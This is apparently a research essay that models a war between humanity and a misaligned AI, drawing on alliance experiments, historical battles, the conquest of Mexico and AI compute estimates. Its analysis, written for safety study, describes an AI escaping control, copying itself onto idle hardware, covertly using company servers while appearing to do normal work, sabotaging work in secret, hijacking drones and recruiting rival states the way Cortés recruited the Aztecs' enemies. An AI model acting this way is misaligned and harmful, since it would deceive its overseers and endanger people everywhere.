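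The separate individuals spent about 150 points each. When allies divided the prize, they spent 127 points each and the single player spent 145, which gave the allies a 64 percent chance of winning. When allies entered a draw, they spent 148 each and the single player spent 116, which gave the allies a 72 percent chance.

Three separate individuals spent about the same on average, so any two of them would together win two-thirds of the time. Sharing by contribution kept the allies' joint chance of winning close to this level, but the even split in *Brothers in arms* reduced it to about half. If all that matters is that somebody other than the single player wins, an alliance with an even split can be worse than no alliance, as the alliance formation puzzle predicts. Even if allies free-ride much less than expected, their effort may not make up for the lost competition between them.

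The implied c is 175 percent for allies who divided the prize and 255 percent for those who entered a draw. These figures are high because the allies were also competing with each other for the prize. They spent far more than a pair maximizing its joint earnings would have, and all of it counted against the outsider. Governments competing for influence after a victory might try harder for the same reason, provided their rivalry led to more effort against the AI and not to sabotage.

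The allies' chance of winning in the draw was as high as 72 percent partly because single players were discouraged. Many gave up or spent very little when they faced an alliance. Women were more likely to do so throughout, while men started with high efforts and cut back after losing. Ke attributed this partly to a human need to belong to a group, which an AI has no obvious reason to share. If the single player had spent 150 points, as the separate individuals did, the allies' chance of winning would have been 66 percent.

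The spending limit may also have favoured the allies. People competing alone spent the maximum of 250 points in about a fifth of their choices, so some might have spent more without the limit. Two allies had 500 points between them and were less likely to run out.

### Who joins an alliance

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers decided who would be in an alliance. In *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) let some of the players choose. Their 231 participants competed in groups of three for 450 points, and allies split the prize evenly. In half the rounds, the computer decided whether two of the players would form an alliance against the third. In the other half, the two players voted, and if they disagreed, the computer chose at random.

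Allies tried harder when they had voted to form the alliance, spending 62.9 points each, compared with 51.9 when the computer imposed it. But the single players could see the votes, and they spent about 13 points more against alliances that followed a vote. The chosen alliances therefore won only slightly more often, 48.2 percent of the time instead of 47.3, and their members earned less. If the odds of winning reflect the ratio of efforts, c was about 90 percent for imposed alliances and 93 percent for chosen ones. A cohesive adversary that watched humans unite could also cancel the benefit by increasing its own effort.

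Players who had spent more than average in contests without alliances were less likely to vote for an alliance. Herbst and colleagues (2015) explained that weakly motivated players have an incentive to join an alliance and free-ride on strongly motivated ones, who therefore prefer to fight alone.

The spending of pairs who disagreed about forming an alliance supports this explanation. Players who had voted against an alliance but ended up in one spent 87.4 points on average, while their partners, who had wanted it, spent only 49.6. When both had voted for it, they spent 59.4 each. The mixed pairs spent more in total, 137 points against 119, but most of that came from the reluctant member. Single players also spent about 14 points more against mixed pairs, which offset much of the gain. A country determined to resist an AI might refuse to join a common defence because it expected the other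 members to leave most of the effort to it.

The table compares the two-person alliances. The figures for chosen and imposed alliances are calculated from their win rates, and the others from average efforts.

| Alliance | Predicted c | Implied c | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of 450 points | 50% | 108% | 52% |
| Even split of 900 points | 50% | 90% | 48% |
| Allies must fight over 450 points | 25% | 81% | 45% |
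| Even split, imposed alliance | 50% | 90% | 47% |
| Even split, chosen alliance | 50% | 93% | 48% |
| Prize divided by contribution | 200% | 175% | 64% |
| Draw weighted by contribution | 200% | 255% | 72% |

### Larger groups and punishment

Most experiments with larger groups set one group against another. Sheremeta's 2015 review describes two, by Abbink and colleagues (2010) and Ahn and colleagues (2011), in which groups of four competed and spent up to five times the predicted amount. Abbink and colleagues also found that groups overspent much more than individuals.

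These contests do not measure c directly, because neither side was a single player. For a rough estimate, suppose that a group of four faced one opponent and that each member gained as much from victory as the opponent would. The group's total effort would be predicted to equal the opponent's if its members free-rode, for a c of 25 percent, and to be four times the opponent's if they cooperated fully. If the group spent five times the free-riding prediction and the opponent overspent by the median 72 percent, the group would outspend the opponent by 2.9 to 1, for a c of 73 percent. If the group spent only three times the prediction against the same opponent, c would be 44 percent.

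Abbink and colleagues also let group members punish each other, which raised effort greatly. This punishment result may be a better guide to how well a single country would mobilize than to how well an alliance would, because governments can punish their own citizens more easily than each other. Sheremeta's review finds that communication within the group, leadership and feedback on how the group is doing compared with its rival also encourage members to cooperate. In an experiment by Sutter and Strassmair (2009), however, communication between the rival groups helped them collude and spend less.

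Researchers still disagree about why group members cooperate so much. One theory, called parochial altruism, is that people evolved to help their own group and harm outsiders. Sheremeta found good evidence for helping the group but less for hostility to outsiders. If cooperation depends mainly on loyalty to the group, it might be weak in a coalition of countries that distrust each other, however much they fear the AI.

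### Applying the results to an AI adversary

Players who overspent in these experiments lost only a few euros, which someone might happily pay to enjoy a game or avoid feeling selfish. Contributing to a war against an AI could mean losing lives and a large part of national income. People might cooperate less when they could lose that much, but people fighting for survival might also cooperate more than students playing for 10 euros.

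The single player was also human. In the basic version of *Brothers in arms*, the single player spent 137 points against the allies' 148. A player maximizing expected earnings would have spent about 110, giving the alliance a 57 percent chance of winning. An AI that cared only about winning might instead have spent all 250 points, cutting the alliance's chance to 37 percent. This extra spending counts towards E, not c, but the calculation shows how much the near-even results depended on the single player spending less than it could.

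Players knew the rules, the size of the prize and who the opponent was. After each round, they also saw how much everyone had spent. Governments facing a misaligned AI might disagree about whether it was hostile, and might not know whether their allies were doing their share. The laboratory results exclude losses from either kind of uncertainty, so the c of a real coalition could be lower even if its members were as loyal as the players.

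In most of these experiments, allies also had equal budgets and stood to win equal shares of the prize. Sheremeta's review finds that when players differ, stronger ones make more effort and weaker ones are more likely to free-ride. It also finds, as the theory of aggregation rules predicts, that groups free-ride least when the weakest member's effort decides the result, and that strong players make the most effort relative to weak ones when the best single effort decides it. The values of c above apply only to tasks where efforts add up.

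The greatest uncertainty is the effect of the number of actors. Sheremeta found that larger groups were more likely to win in every experiment on group size, even when theory predicted otherwise. But this finding, like Esteban and Ray's similar result, does not show what happens when the same human population is split into more actors.

We can roughly estimate that effect by assuming that c falls by the same proportion each time the number of actors doubles.

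| If two actors keep | Ten actors keep | 200 actors keep |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 45% |
| 81% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.5% |

For a 90 percent chance of winning, humanity would have to keep 9.1 percent of its strength in Christiano's case, with E = m = 1, and 75 percent with a 4-to-1 lead and m = 2. Two hundred actors would comfortably meet the first requirement if pairs keep 81 percent or more of their strength, but would fall far short if pairs keep only half. Even ten actors would miss the second requirement on the most favourable of these assumptions.

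## Historical wars and conquests

Wars have had far higher stakes than laboratory experiments, in which players risked a few euros, and historians have recorded the size and outcome of hundreds of battles. But a coalition may lose because its members coordinated badly, because its enemy had more resources or used them more effectively, or because it was unlucky, and we can't separate these causes from the outcome alone. Economists have therefore made more progress in estimating decisiveness, m, than coordination efficiency, c.

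### Decisiveness in battle

In the ratio form, the logarithm of a side's odds of winning equals m times the logarithm of the ratio of efforts. A researcher can estimate m from a list of battles by logistic regression, which fits a probability curve to the wins and losses. Hwang (2009) did this with two sets of battles in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*.

The first set comes from a military encyclopedia of 1908 and gives the number of soldiers on each side in 315 European battles. Hwang calls them seventeenth-century battles, although about a third belong to the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. For each battle, Hwang chose at random whether to record the winner's result or the loser's. Hwang also included terms for particular armies and wars, to allow for differences in fighting quality. The second set has 188 observations from the Second World War, compiled by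 Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel. It contains only the ratio of the two sides' "combat power", an index that reflects more than troop numbers.

| | European battles | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 315 | 188 |
| Measure of effort | Soldiers | Combat power index |
| Estimated m | 0.70 | 3.42 |
| Standard error | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Outcomes correctly predicted | 67.6% | 84.0% |
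| Chance of winning with a 2-to-1 advantage | 62% | 91% |

The last row applies the ratio form to Hwang's estimates and assumes equal fighting quality. Guessing at random would predict half the outcomes correctly.

The gap between the two estimates has a large effect on break-even cohesion, c*. The figures below assume that E is 1.

| Resource ratio | Target chance | c* if m = 0.70 | c* if m = 3.42 |
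|---|---|---|---|
| R = 99 | 90% | 23% | 1.9% |
| R = 99 | 99% | 717% | 3.9% |
| R = 4 | 90% | 577% | 48% |

If m is 0.70, even a perfectly united humanity with a 99-to-1 lead would win only 96 percent of the time. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since the European estimate is consistent with any m from about 0.47 to 0.94. As m rises across that range, c* for a 90 percent chance of winning at R = 99 falls from more than 100 percent to about 10 percent.

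War may have become more decisive between the two periods, but the difference could also come from how Hwang's sources measured effort. Jia and colleagues point out that morale, intelligence and logistics matter in battle but are hard to quantify, so a headcount measures effort with error. Random error usually pulls an estimate of m towards zero. In an ordinary linear regression, errors that vary as much as the true values halve the estimate. Dupuy's index could make m too high if he adjusted its weights in the light of known results, because it would then predict those results too well.

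The 188 wartime observations also appear to be 94 engagements entered twice, once from each side, since the smallest ratio (0.1326) is the reciprocal of the largest (7.54) and the median is exactly 1. Double entry would leave the estimate of m about the same but make its standard error too small. The correct standard error would be about 0.96, which would make the data consistent with any m from about 1.5 to 5.3. For the European battles, Hwang ran a second version that entered both sides and corrected the standard error for it, which gave an m of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.13.

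#### The ratio form against the difference form

The European battles provide some evidence on which contest success function to use. Hwang derived a general formula with an extra parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The parameter's estimated value was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, close to the ratio form and far from the difference form. Excluding battles with armies of more than 100,000 gave an estimate of almost exactly 1.

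The fitted difference form also makes the odd prediction that an army would need about 111,000 more soldiers than its enemy for a 90 percent chance of winning, though the average army in the data had only about 21,000. Hwang called the preference for the ratio form tentative. Jia and colleagues are more pessimistic about such comparisons in general, and cite a survey that found it would take an unrealistic amount of data to distinguish two of the leading models. Hwang may have been able to tell the two forms apart because the armies ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 soldiers, so the same lead in soldiers could correspond to very different ratios.

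#### Conditions that wars rarely meet

Jia and colleagues list the conditions that make data suitable for estimating a contest success function. Contests should have only two parties, because coalitions complicate the strategy. Individuals are better than teams, because a team's result also depends on how well its members work together and how much they free-ride. The battles best suited to estimating m therefore provide the least evidence about c.

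Another condition, which goes back to the mathematician Lester Ford, is that two groups of contestants must have met before results can be used to rate a member of one against a member of the other. Humans have fought thousands of battles against each other but no war against an AI, so the effectiveness multiplier, E, can't be estimated from military history.

Effort can also respond to the course of the contest. When Jia estimated contest success functions from professional basketball, he dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players in that situation. He also dropped games from the last weeks of the season, when some teams had nothing left to play for. Commanders similarly send reserves to a battle that is going badly, or withdraw troops from one they have already won, so the recorded size of an army may partly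 result from how the fighting went.

#### From battles to wars

Decisiveness (m) can be low for battles and high for wars. Suppose a war ends when one side has won n more battles than the other, and the ratio of efforts is the same in every battle. By the gambler's ruin formula that Park and Tegmark used, the odds of winning the war are the odds of winning a battle raised to the power n, so m for the war is n times m for a battle. If m is 0.70 for a battle and n is 5, m for the war is 3.5, and a side with a 2-to-1 advantage in effort wins 92 percent of wars but only 62 percent of battles.

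A long conflict with an AI could therefore be much more decisive than any single clash. That would favour humans only if their effective effort exceeded the AI's throughout. If a single cyberattack or engineered disease decided the conflict, the lower figure would be the better guide.

Evidence from international disputes gives less support for predicting outcomes from resources. The usual measure of relative military power, the capability ratio, is one country's share of the two sides' combined capabilities, as measured by an index of population, urban population, steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. Carroll and Kenkel, in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), found this ratio barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They then used machine learning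 to build a better predictor from the same underlying data.

A ratio with almost no predictive power implies an m near zero if taken literally, but the improvement from machine learning suggests that the index, which weights its six components equally, was partly at fault. A figure such as R = 99 has the same weakness, because the side that leads in population or wealth may not lead in whatever decides the conflict.

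### What coalitions lose

An article in Military Strategy Magazine covers 492 major battles in 62 wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Nearly a quarter of the sides were battlefield coalitions, meaning forces from different countries that fought together. These coalitions won almost 54 percent of their battles.

In the ratio form, a 54 percent chance of winning means the coalitions' effective effort was 5 to 26 percent greater than their opponents', depending on which of Hwang's values of m we use. The ratio of the two sides' effective efforts is cR/E, so we need the resource ratio, R/E, to find c.

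| If coalitions' average resource ratio was | Implied c if m = 3.42 | Implied c if m = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105% | 126% |
| 1.5 | 70% | 84% |
| 2 | 52% | 63% |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that E is 1 and that all the coalitions are alike. The same 54 percent could come from coalitions that lost nothing through division or from coalitions that wasted half of a 2-to-1 advantage.

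*The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* addresses the problem more directly, arguing that free-riding and competition between partners make a coalition's power differ from the sum of its members' power. It estimates each country's force multiplier, which plays much the same role as E, by fitting a combined model of crisis bargaining and war-fighting to data on how international disputes escalated and ended. This approach can in principle distinguish weak members from those who hold back. But the data record outcomes and not effort, so the amount of free-riding must be inferred from the model's assumptions about how partners behave. The laboratory experiments suggest caution about this inference, because allies in them tried much harder than similar assumptions predict.

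Changes in command might provide a cleaner comparison, since the same partners fight before and after. In the spring of 1918, a German advance convinced the Allies on the Western Front to place their armies under one French commander, Ferdinand Foch. He stopped the advance and then coordinated an offensive that ended the war in November. This looks like a sharp rise in c. But large numbers of American troops were also arriving in those months, which raised R, and the failed advance had exhausted the German army. We can't tell how much unified command contributed to the victory.

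Graham, Gartzke and Fariss suggest in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* that partners can add legitimacy and confidence as well as soldiers, and that democracies tend to win wars partly because they fight in larger and more powerful coalitions. If a partner's presence makes the others fight better, c could exceed 100 percent. Neither this argument nor the 54 percent win rate implies a specific discount on coalition strength.

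### Wars that nobody fought

Both kinds of evidence are subject to selection bias. Commanders choose when to fight and governments choose whom to join, so the recorded cases differ from those that didn't happen.

Suppose numbers matter a great deal, with an m of 2. An army outnumbered 2 to 1 in open country has only a 20 percent chance of winning, so it retreats if it can. It fights only if something makes up for its lack of numbers, such as a fortress that doubles each soldier's effectiveness. The battles that take place are then roughly even whatever the numbers, and a researcher who doesn't account for the fortresses will estimate an m close to zero. Hwang's results changed little when he allowed for battles fought at garrisons, but commanders have many other advantages that the data don't record.

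A government that expects to lose a war can concede beforehand. The disputes that reach the battlefield are therefore disproportionately those in which the two sides disagreed about who would win, which is one reason visible resources predict the outcomes of wars poorly. An AI with an obvious advantage might likewise win concessions without fighting.

Selection effects can bias the estimate of c in either direction. States may join a side because it is already winning, which makes coalitions look more effective than they are, or they may join forces only against an unusually strong enemy, which makes coalitions look less effective. Graham and colleagues add that democracies may give up less by joining a coalition, because the victors can more easily share what democracies fight for without each getting less. If so, the coalitions that form are the ones whose members have the least to disagree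 about.

This last bias could be large. Suppose half of all possible coalitions would keep 90 percent of their strength and the other half only 30 percent. If only the first half form, c measured from the historical record would be 90 percent, though the average for all possible coalitions is 60 percent. A war against an AI that threatened everyone would call for a coalition of all states, including many that have never been willing to fight on the same side.

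### The conquest of Mexico

People often cite conquests by small forces in the debate on AI takeover. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that a small group can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, only moderately better technology and little local knowledge. He concluded that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people often think. After readers objected that disease was a major reason the conquests succeeded, he added that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

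His three examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized several ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Pizarro captured the Inca ruler in 1532 with 168 men, just as a civil war between two claimants to the throne was ending. The conquest of Mexico is the best documented of the three and shows the effects of division most clearly.

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses. The Aztec Empire had several million subjects, who outnumbered the Spaniards by thousands to one. Two years later the Spaniards held the ruins of its capital, Tenochtitlan. They would have needed an enormous E to do this alone.

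Cortés wrote that he began the siege of Tenochtitlan in the spring of 1521 with about 900 Spaniards and more than 75,000 indigenous warriors. Many of the warriors came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that the Aztecs had fought for decades, and others came from Texcoco, one of the three cities that had jointly ruled the empire. His figures for allies are round numbers that we can't check, but if they are roughly right, Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the besieging army.

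An earlier battle shows how much allies mattered. In June 1520, Cortés had about 1,300 Spaniards in Tenochtitlan, according to Bernal Díaz, one of his soldiers. That was more than he would have for the siege, but he had only a few thousand Tlaxcalans. The inhabitants drove them out and killed hundreds of Spaniards in one night. The survivors escaped to Tlaxcala, which sheltered them, and they won when they returned with tens of thousands of allies.

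#### Technology and disease

The Spaniards had steel weapons, horses, crossbows and guns throughout, but for the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521 they also built 13 small warships. The city stood on an island in a lake, and the ships let the Spaniards cut off its food and protect their men on the causeways. Local porters carried the timbers overland from Tlaxcala, and Cortés reported that 8,000 local labourers worked for 50 days on the canal that took the ships to the lake. Much of the Spaniards' effectiveness therefore came from resources that Mexican states supplied.

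Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520. It killed a large part of the population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, who had ruled for only a few months. Few Spaniards fell ill, because most had survived the disease as children. But the epidemic also killed many people in Tlaxcala and other cities allied with Cortés, so it did not simply shift the balance of numbers towards him. It killed experienced rulers on both sides, and Cortés gained influence over who replaced some of his allies' rulers. An AI that released a disease would have a greater advantage than the Spaniards, because it could not catch the disease and might not need human allies who could.

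#### Idle neighbours and hostile ones

A rough calculation shows why it matters that the Tlaxcalans and others changed sides instead of staying at home. Nobody knows how many people defended Tenochtitlan. Suppose 900 Spaniards and 75,000 allies attacked 100,000 defenders, and each ally fought as well as a defender. The table shows how many defenders each Spaniard would have had to match for an even fight.

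| What the 75,000 did | Defenders each Spaniard had to match |
|---|---|
| Helped to defend the city | 194 |
| Stayed at home | 111 |
| Joined the attack | 28 |

If there were only 75,000 defenders, the allies would have matched them without any Spaniards. An estimate of E that ignored the allies would therefore be much too high, and applying it to an AI would overestimate what the AI could do alone.

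In the last two rows, 100,000 of a possible 175,000 warriors defended the city, so c is 57 percent in both. For a case like Mexico, we therefore need the break-even formula for defection.

Some of Tenochtitlan's neighbours stayed idle. The Purépecha state to the west, an old rival of the Aztecs, refused their appeals for help. Tlaxcala did the Aztecs more damage by giving Cortés soldiers, food and a place to recover.

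The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards when they first arrived, then decided that the Aztecs were the greater threat, so in their view they were not failing to coordinate against a common enemy. Their descendants received privileges under Spanish rule that other peoples did not. A value of c for Mexico compares actual events with a united resistance that hardly anyone there wanted at the time. The same problem could arise with an AI if a government thought a rival state was more dangerous, especially if the AI offered help against that rival.

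The Spaniards were not a cohesive adversary either. Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba, who sent a much larger force to arrest him in 1520. Cortés defeated it and persuaded most of its men to join him, which is why he had 1,300 Spaniards that June. Kokotajlo took the conquerors' disunity as further evidence that takeover can be easy. Because of that disunity, we also can't learn from Mexico how much an adversary gains from cohesion. Cortés was better than his opponents at recruiting from other groups, including his own side's rivals.

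### The Allies in the Second World War

The coalition that defeated Germany, Italy and Japan was divided too. The Soviet Union and the Western powers each feared that the other would make a separate peace, and they argued for years about when to invade France. Britain and the United States set up a joint military staff, but the Soviet Union did not join it and did not go to war with Japan until August 1945.

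The Allies had a large economic advantage, though nowhere near 99 to 1. Mark Harrison's *The Economics of World War II* (1998) estimates that the Allied great powers' total output was about 2.1 times that of the Axis great powers in 1942, 3.1 times in 1944 and 5 times in 1945. The later ratios partly reflect the Allies' success, since Italy changed sides and the Axis lost territory. The 1942 ratio is therefore the best one for estimating how large an advantage the Allies needed.

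With R = 2.1 and E = 1, the Allies needed to keep 48 percent of their strength (c = 0.48) for an even chance of winning. Because a side can win against the odds, this single victory is weak evidence that they kept at least about half their strength, unless wars are highly decisive.

| If the Allies' c was | Chance of winning if m = 0.70 | Chance of winning if m = 3.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 93% |
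| 50% | 51% | 54% |
| 25% | 39% | 10% |

A perfectly united coalition is about nine times as likely to win as one that kept only a quarter of its strength at the higher value of m, but less than twice as likely at the lower value. To distinguish reliably between a c of 50 percent and one of 100 percent, a researcher would need about ten comparable wars at the higher value and about 140 at the lower one, which is far more wars on this scale than historians have to study.

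The calculation also depends on how well the Axis fought. Hwang notes that Dupuy found German forces consistently more efficient in combat than the Allies. If that made the Axis as a whole a fifth more effective per unit of output, the Allies needed 57 percent coordination for an even chance instead of 48 percent. But Germany and Japan hardly coordinated at all, and Japan kept a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union while Germany was fighting for survival on the Eastern Front. If the two sides were equally effective but the Axis lost 40 percent of its potential strength in this way, the Allies needed only 29 percent coordination. The outcome of a war between two coalitions therefore partly reflects their relative unity, but a cohesive AI would lose no strength to poor coordination.

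The Axis gained most from its opponents' divisions when those divisions gave it resources. Under a pact signed in 1939, the Soviet Union supplied Germany with oil, grain and metals until the day Germany invaded it in 1941. After France surrendered in 1940, much of its industry worked for Germany. The United States later sent its allies about 50 billion dollars' worth of supplies under the Lend-Lease programme, roughly a fifth of it to the Soviet Union. Countries that disagreed about strategy could still contribute, because trucks, food and fuel added to the Allies' total strength even without a common command.

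The Allies also had time to unite. They survived the loss of France and much of the western Soviet Union because Britain was an island, Soviet territory was vast and American factories were out of reach. Their survival shows that a divided side can recover if no single blow destroys it, as in Park and Tegmark's model, but not that it could recover from an enemy able to strike every member at once.

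Finally, the Axis did much to create the coalition that beat it. The Soviet Union entered the war against Germany because Germany invaded it, and the United States entered because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and Germany then declared war. Cortés instead fought one enemy and recruited its rivals. An AI that planned carefully would be more likely to do the same, so the Allies' c may be higher than humanity would achieve.

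## How large and how effective the AI side could be

No AI system has yet been a side in a war, so estimates of the resources one would have start from the hardware that AI runs on. Holden Karnofsky published the best-known estimate in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AIs only about as capable as people could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together.

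### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky took his framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. His calculation has five steps:

1. Around 2036, a developer trains one system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
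2. Training it takes 10^30 FLOP.
3. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second, about a tenth of the report's central estimate.
4. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years.
5. The computing power that trained the system could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The world had about 5 billion people of working age, so the copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of them.

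If every copy turned against humanity and did as much work as one person, R, measured in workers, would be between 10 and 20. Karnofsky treated this as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, which might quickly bring their number into the billions.

The result depends heavily on how much compute it takes to run a copy. At the report's central estimate, the same training budget would support only about 30 million copies, and R would be about 160. But Karnofsky noted that using the central estimates throughout would give more copies, because they also imply a larger training run.

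Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions whether the training hardware would be free to run copies. A developer that wants to keep improving its AI needs that hardware to train the next model. A misaligned system, however, might avoid training a successor and could run copies of itself on all the hardware it controlled.

### Counts based on existing chips

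Newer estimates use hardware that companies already have. One is *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* by Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI. It first uses OpenAI's chips and usage in 2025 to estimate how many tokens, the word fragments that language models process, GPT-5 could produce in a day. The chips that OpenAI used to run models could produce 10 to 100 trillion, while the volume of user messages suggests about 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate is 19 trillion.

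Converting tokens into workers is harder. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens. By that measure, it equals 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do.

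Dividing the same computing power by an estimate of what the human brain uses gives about 100,000 workers, 70 times fewer than 7 million. Using Karnofsky's lower estimate of the computing power each worker needs gives just over a million. The choice of method therefore changes the estimate about as much as several years of hardware growth would.

These figures are for OpenAI alone, which had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million. If everyone used their chips as OpenAI does, the world's AI hardware could run about 95 million workers, and R would be about 50. Scaling Epoch AI's interval in the same way gives an R between about 1 and 900.

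*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. One of its methods divides AI companies' revenue, about $90 billion a year in early 2026, by the price of running an AI worker. This measures the work customers paid for, which can be much less than the chips could do. A misaligned AI that took over the hardware would not need paying customers, so the higher figure is more relevant to a conflict.

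On October 2, 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis concluding that the AI hardware now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The country had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*, another estimate of the AI population. An agent does not necessarily do as much as a worker, but the comparison suggests that the hundreds of millions of AIs Karnofsky described could arrive well before 2036. However, Karnofsky assumed that each AI could do everything a remote worker can, and current agents still cannot.

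The number of potential AI workers is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling each year and nothing else changed, 95 million AI workers would become 5 billion in less than four years. More efficient models would shorten that time, while shortages of money, chips or electricity would lengthen it. Forecasts that also assume faster AI progress are even more speculative. The *Compute Forecast* that supports the AI 2027 scenario by Kokotajlo and others says that its later sections depend heavily on the scenario's rapid gains in AI capability.

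### The ratio depends on the unit

The two sides can also be compared by electricity use and revenue. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice what New York City uses. World electricity use averages more than 3,000 gigawatts. AI companies' revenue of 90 billion dollars is less than 0.1% of world output, which is more than 100 trillion dollars.

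Nobody has published a count of the weapons that AI systems control. Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, after a visit, that most drones in Ukraine in 2024 still had human pilots and needed a communications link to them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes semi-autonomous drones as already changing battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East, but identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the American armed forces' adoption of AI. *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat*, an NDTV opinion article, puts the US Army's drone purchases at 50,000 a year, compared with 4 million a year made in Ukraine. If an AI hijacked all the drones the Army buys in a year, it would therefore control a small fraction of the number Ukraine makes in that time.

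The table shows R if all of the AI resources in each row changed sides, and if only a tenth did. The ratios are rough calculations from the figures above, not published estimates.

| Unit | AI resources | Compared with | R if all change sides | R if a tenth do | Source for AI resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 95 million | 5 billion people of working age | 50 | 500 | Scaled up from Epoch AI |
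| AI computing power | 15 million H100 equivalents | The same chips | 0 | 9 | Epoch AI |
| Money per year | $90 billion | $100 trillion | 1,100 | 11,000 | *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* |
| Electricity | 10 gigawatts | 3,000 gigawatts | 300 | 3,000 | The Decoder |
| Drones per year | 50,000 (US Army) | 4 million (Ukraine) | 80 | 800 | NDTV |

The money row is out of date because AI revenue has risen sharply since early 2026, but R would still be over 500 if revenue had doubled. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking has also grown, from 0.7 to 1.4 percent of US output by the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The rest of the US economy is still about 70 times as large as that spending.

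The relevant row depends on how the two sides fight. Computing power would limit an AI that searched for flaws in software, and money would limit one that hired people or bought land. A war of attrition would depend on weapons and the factories that make them. An AI could also exchange one resource for another, for example by using its computing power to earn money. Christiano's 99-to-1 case therefore describes a different AI depending on which resource the ratio counts.

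### Who controls the AI

The table's "AI resources" column counts everything that AI systems use or earn, or, in the last row, everything they might capture. A misaligned system would control only part of this, and the rest would help humans. Aligned AI counts on the human side, as does a misaligned system that people have contained and can still use, though c is lower if that system secretly does poor work. Once a system has escaped human control, its resources count on the AI side.

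Let A be the resources of all AI systems and H be everything else that humans have. If misaligned systems control a fraction s of A, then

R = (H + (1 − s)A) / (sA)

The effect of s depends on how much of the world's work AI does.

| Work that AI does | R if s = 1% | R if s = 10% | R if s = 50% | R if s = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fiftieth as much as people | 5,100 | 510 | 100 | 50 |
| As much as people | 199 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
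| Ten times as much as people | 109 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The first row roughly matches the hardware of early 2026, although AI cannot yet do every kind of work. In that row, humans outnumber the AI side 50 to 1 even if every AI system turns against them. Once AI does as much work as people, the human lead depends mostly on s. An AI side that controlled half of all AI would be outnumbered 3 to 1. That is close to the 4-to-1 lead at which humans need 75 percent coordination for a 90 percent chance of winning with m = 2.

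In this model, shutting down suspect systems weakens the human side. Suppose AI does as much work as people, and a tenth of it is misaligned and can't be shut down. If people shut down all the remaining systems because they can't tell which to trust, R falls from 19 to 10. Shutting them down may still be better than leaving them on, since further defections would weaken the human side and strengthen the AI side.

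Ownership of the hardware is a poor guide to s. AI developers mostly rent their chips, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains, and other firms rent much of what Google owns, so Google's own AI laboratory can't use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If a misaligned system captured all of that, R would be between about 2 and 4 in this unit. Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If the system captured all of that instead, R would be about 3.

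Concentrated ownership could also make a joint response easier. Five American companies held 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so a handful of executives could shut most of it down. But they would first have to know that something was wrong. Karnofsky imagined AIs that appeared to do their normal work while using a company's servers for their own purposes, or that recruited people to rent servers for them.

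He also considered a world that limited human-level AI to a small part of its hardware. A single escaped system could then copy itself onto the remaining machines, where few other AIs would compete for space. Idle chips therefore help humans only while humans control them.

### What makes each unit more effective

An AI side could achieve more per unit than people because it thinks faster, is more skilled, or can copy what it has learned. How much of this advantage belongs in E depends on the unit R is measured in.

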